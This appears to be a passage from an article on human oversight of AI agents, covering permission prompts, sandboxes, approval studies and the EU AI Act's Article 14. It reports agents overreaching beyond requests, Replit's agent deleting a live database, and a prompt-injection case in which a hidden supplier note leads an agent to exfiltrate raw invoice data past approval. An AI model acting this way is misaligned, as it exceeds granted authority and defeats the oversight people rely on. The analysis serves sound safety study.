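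People mostly used the rules to put off the decision, choosing "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for ten. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, users had approved 133 when asked, and the other 15 ran automatically. Every action in the private information category was overreach, so "never" would have blocked them all without affecting the day's tasks. But 23 of the 35 people chose "ask" for that category, perhaps because they couldn't know what the assistant would need.

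It is unclear why people in this group approved so many actions. Selection explains part of the difference in approval rates, because their "never" rules had already removed some actions they would probably have denied. But selection can't explain the lower blocking rate, which counts the removed actions as blocked. People may have felt that writing rules had already dealt with the risk, but Yan did not collect evidence that could confirm this.

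Some of the overreach may have been welcome. Nearly everyone who was asked let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, which counted as overreach in the study because nobody had requested it. But people in the rules group sometimes approved actions they had ruled out before the simulation. When a prompt asked them about something they had said the assistant should never do, they approved it in 24 of 56 cases.

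The study took about 11 minutes per person, and nobody's real money or data was at risk. Yan also recruited extra people for the rules group after the random assignment had ended, although the original random sample showed a similar gap of 25 points. The automatic review passed every overreaching action to the user, so this experiment doesn't show how well a model would block them. Cutting the prompts from 18 to 10 didn't make people noticeably better at judging the rest. Fewer prompts might matter more over a working day, when people would otherwise see hundreds.

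Yan's participants blocked 60% of overreach when they approved every action, while Anthropic's testers rejected only 14% of dangerous commands. The tasks were too different for this to show that non-programmers are better supervisors. In Yan's study, more than a third of the simulated assistant's requests were overreach, so participants had good reason to stay alert, and the prompts described each action in plain language. Anthropic's testers saw only one dangerous request in a session and had to recognise it from a command.

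### Sandboxes, plans and clearer prompts

A sandbox limits what an agent can reach, for example by confining it to one folder and blocking internet access. This protection works equally well whether or not the user is paying attention. But Anthropic says sandboxes take a lot of upkeep, because somebody has to configure each new capability, and that any task that needs the network breaks the isolation. People in a hurry may then make the sandbox too permissive. Wang and colleagues attribute the deletion of a live database by Replit's coding agent in July 2025 to a sandbox that let the agent change live data during development work. A sandbox also can't prevent damage to the files inside it.

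Claude Code users reject plans much more often than individual actions, but nobody has measured how many dangerous plans they catch. An agent can also depart from a good plan after the user approves it.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an example that would get past both a plan review and an ordinary prompt. A user asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. While the agent is working, instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead it to copy the raw invoice data into a file. It then asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient and the file's name looks ordinary, so the prompt looks harmless unless the user knows how the agent made the file.

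The researchers tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, 20 for each kind. The first gave only a short description of the action, and the second added exact details, such as the file and recipient. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but stated their combined effect in one place, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice data. Each person judged six safe and six unsafe requests.

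| Prompt | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Comprehension score | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 seconds |
| Instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 seconds |
| Combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Unsafe approvals fell by 22.5 points when people saw the full log instead of the short description, and by another 8.3 points when the prompt stated the combined effect. The second drop could be due to chance. For violations that depended on a chain of steps, people who saw either of the last two prompts approved seven unsafe requests out of 30.

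The better prompts took about twice as long to answer as the short description. Answering 50 a day would take about 28 minutes with the most informative version and 14 with the simplest. People who were tired of prompts would probably stop reading the longer ones, but a test of 12 decisions in 20 minutes is too short to show whether they would. Half of the requests in the test were also unsafe, which is far from normal conditions.

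A prompt can state an action's consequences only if the software has worked them out. Hossain and colleagues' monitor detected 89.2% of violations in a separate test. A user who sees a reassuring summary of a violation it missed may be worse off than one who sees no summary. The researchers also let the monitor block actions by itself, which cut harmful effects from 43.3% to 5.0% for one agent.

These methods can support one another. A sandbox can limit the worst damage and a classifier can handle routine actions, which leaves the user time for a few well-explained questions about what they want. Existing products offer little of this. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examined five commercial agents and found that users often had to choose between frequent prompts and automatic reviewers that gave them little information or control. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode,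 for example, required approval for every action covered by its permission settings, and the researchers found no way to approve anything in advance.

### Hidden repairs and empty approvals

Agents can appear more reliable than they are when people keep correcting them. Suppose an agent completes 80 out of 100 tasks correctly by itself, and users help it get another 15 right by interrupting it or explaining the task again. The company's records show a 95% success rate. If the company lets the agent work overnight with nobody watching, failures rise from 5 in 100 to 20.

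These repairs can greatly improve an agent's results. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Vijayvargiya and colleagues in which letting agents ask people for clarification improved task success by up to 74%. A company that wants to know how an agent will perform alone should test it alone, or at least record how often people step in. Otherwise it may see good results and remove the supervision that helped produce them.

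A success rate can also leave out the harm an agent does while doing its task. In Yan's experiment, the assistant completed at least 94% of the necessary actions whether users had to approve every action or review was automatic, and completion was also high with users' own rules. But the average number of overreaching actions that went ahead ranged from 2.8 to 4.2 per person, depending on the type of oversight.

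Approval records have a similar weakness. With Hossain and colleagues' simplest prompt, people approved 176 requests, 66 of them unsafe, and a record of those decisions would show all 176 as authorised by a person. The time people take doesn't separate careful approvals from careless ones very well either, because people took longer with the full log than with the combined effect but scored no better on comprehension.

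A company can measure scrutiny more directly by planting requests that look dangerous, as Anthropic did, and changing only the text of the request so that nothing harmful runs. If its staff catch about 14% of them, the company would need roughly 185 planted requests to estimate that rate to within five percentage points. Spread across a large team over several months, these requests would add few prompts for any one person.

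### Human oversight in law

The European Union's AI Act classes some AI systems as high-risk, and its *Article 14* requires companies to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what a system can and can't do, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

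Article 14 does not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set its start date at 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Systems already on the market by then are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists recruitment, credit scoring, education and law enforcement among the Annex III uses. It does not list writing software, so most coding agents will probably fall outside Article 14. The experiments are still relevant to the law's assumption that people who can override a system will do so when they should.

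*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) reads Article 14 as requiring that a person be able to override the system, not merely be present. Each of Anthropic's testers could have done so by rejecting the dangerous command with one click, but 910 approved it. Article 14 also requires oversight to be effective, so a regulator could ask for evidence that people use their powers well. The Commission could ask for such evidence in the guidelines it has to publish on how to apply the article.

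Making people aware of automation bias is unlikely to be enough. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law focuses on AI providers and does not adequately address how design and context cause the bias. A provider can warn a bank's staff about over-reliance, but the bank decides how many cases each person must review in an hour. The Act does require organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to competent, trained people with enough authority.

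Article 14 sets a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely, for example from their faces. At least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for police and border control. Separate checks help most when the two people make different mistakes, but a poor photograph that misleads one will probably mislead the other.

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, published several years before these experiments, Green (2022) made a broader case against relying on such checks. He examined 41 policy documents and found that most of the available research contradicted their assumption that people can reliably correct an algorithm. For example, police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode recommendations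 to release defendants, and many of these overrides made outcomes worse. Green adds that automation bias has persisted in experiments even after training and explicit instructions to verify the output.

His second objection is that these policies can do harm by reassuring the public that a faulty algorithm is safe to use and by shifting the blame from the officials who chose it to the junior staff who operate it. Approval logs make it easier to shift the blame. In Yan's rules group, a log would have shown that users had authorised nine-tenths of the overreach that went ahead, even though the assistant had proposed all of it.

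Some official guidance tries to prevent rubber-stamping by treating decisions as fully automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. By that standard, a 97% approval rate would look suspicious even if 97% of the requests were safe and people were right to approve them. Pressure to disagree more often would then lead people to reject safe requests. Green argues that officials who want frequent overrides because they distrust an algorithm should improve it or stop using it.

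Most replies to this kind of criticism accept that human oversight often fails but don't conclude that it must. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) argues that whether oversight works depends on the system's technical design, the overseer and the conditions they work in. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues that the law should distinguish between arrangements by how much they allow a person to achieve, and should avoid blaming people for failures they couldn't control. *The Human Oversight Fallacy* questions the AI Act's assumptions about human judgement but still considers oversight a necessary safeguard.

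The experiments with agents give these replies some support. Similar volunteers approved 55% of unsafe requests with one prompt and 24% with another, so the design of the check matters a great deal. Green cites studies in which explanations of an algorithm's output didn't help people and sometimes made them trust wrong answers more. The better prompts in Hossain and colleagues' study described what the agent had done and was about to do, rather than explaining a model's reasoning, and people could compare those descriptions with their own instructions. A judge who receives a risk score can't check it in a similar way, because the outcome it predicts hasn't happened yet. Green's pessimism seems more justified for predictions about people than for actions with visible effects.

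Good design may not be enough if overseers lose the skill to judge what they see. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) points out that people keep this skill through practice, and that AI systems now do the work that used to give them that practice. Bainbridge made the same argument about plant operators in 1983. *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* notes that overseers may also have the wrong incentives. For example, an employee whose manager counts completed cases has a reason to approve quickly.

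For these reasons, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats oversight first as a matter of organisation and then of interface design. It recommends matching the type of oversight to the stakes, so that a person decides individual cases only when they exceed a certain value or affect vulnerable people. This would focus reviewers' attention where mistakes matter most, provided the organisation also gives them enough time.

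Green proposes requiring government agencies to justify an algorithm before they use it. An agency would have to show that the algorithm suits the decision and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works, then publish this justification and win public approval. Results from planted errors would be suitable evidence, and they would be much harder to produce if the oversight were only nominal. But the people who review these justifications will also have limited time, and they may come to approve most of them.
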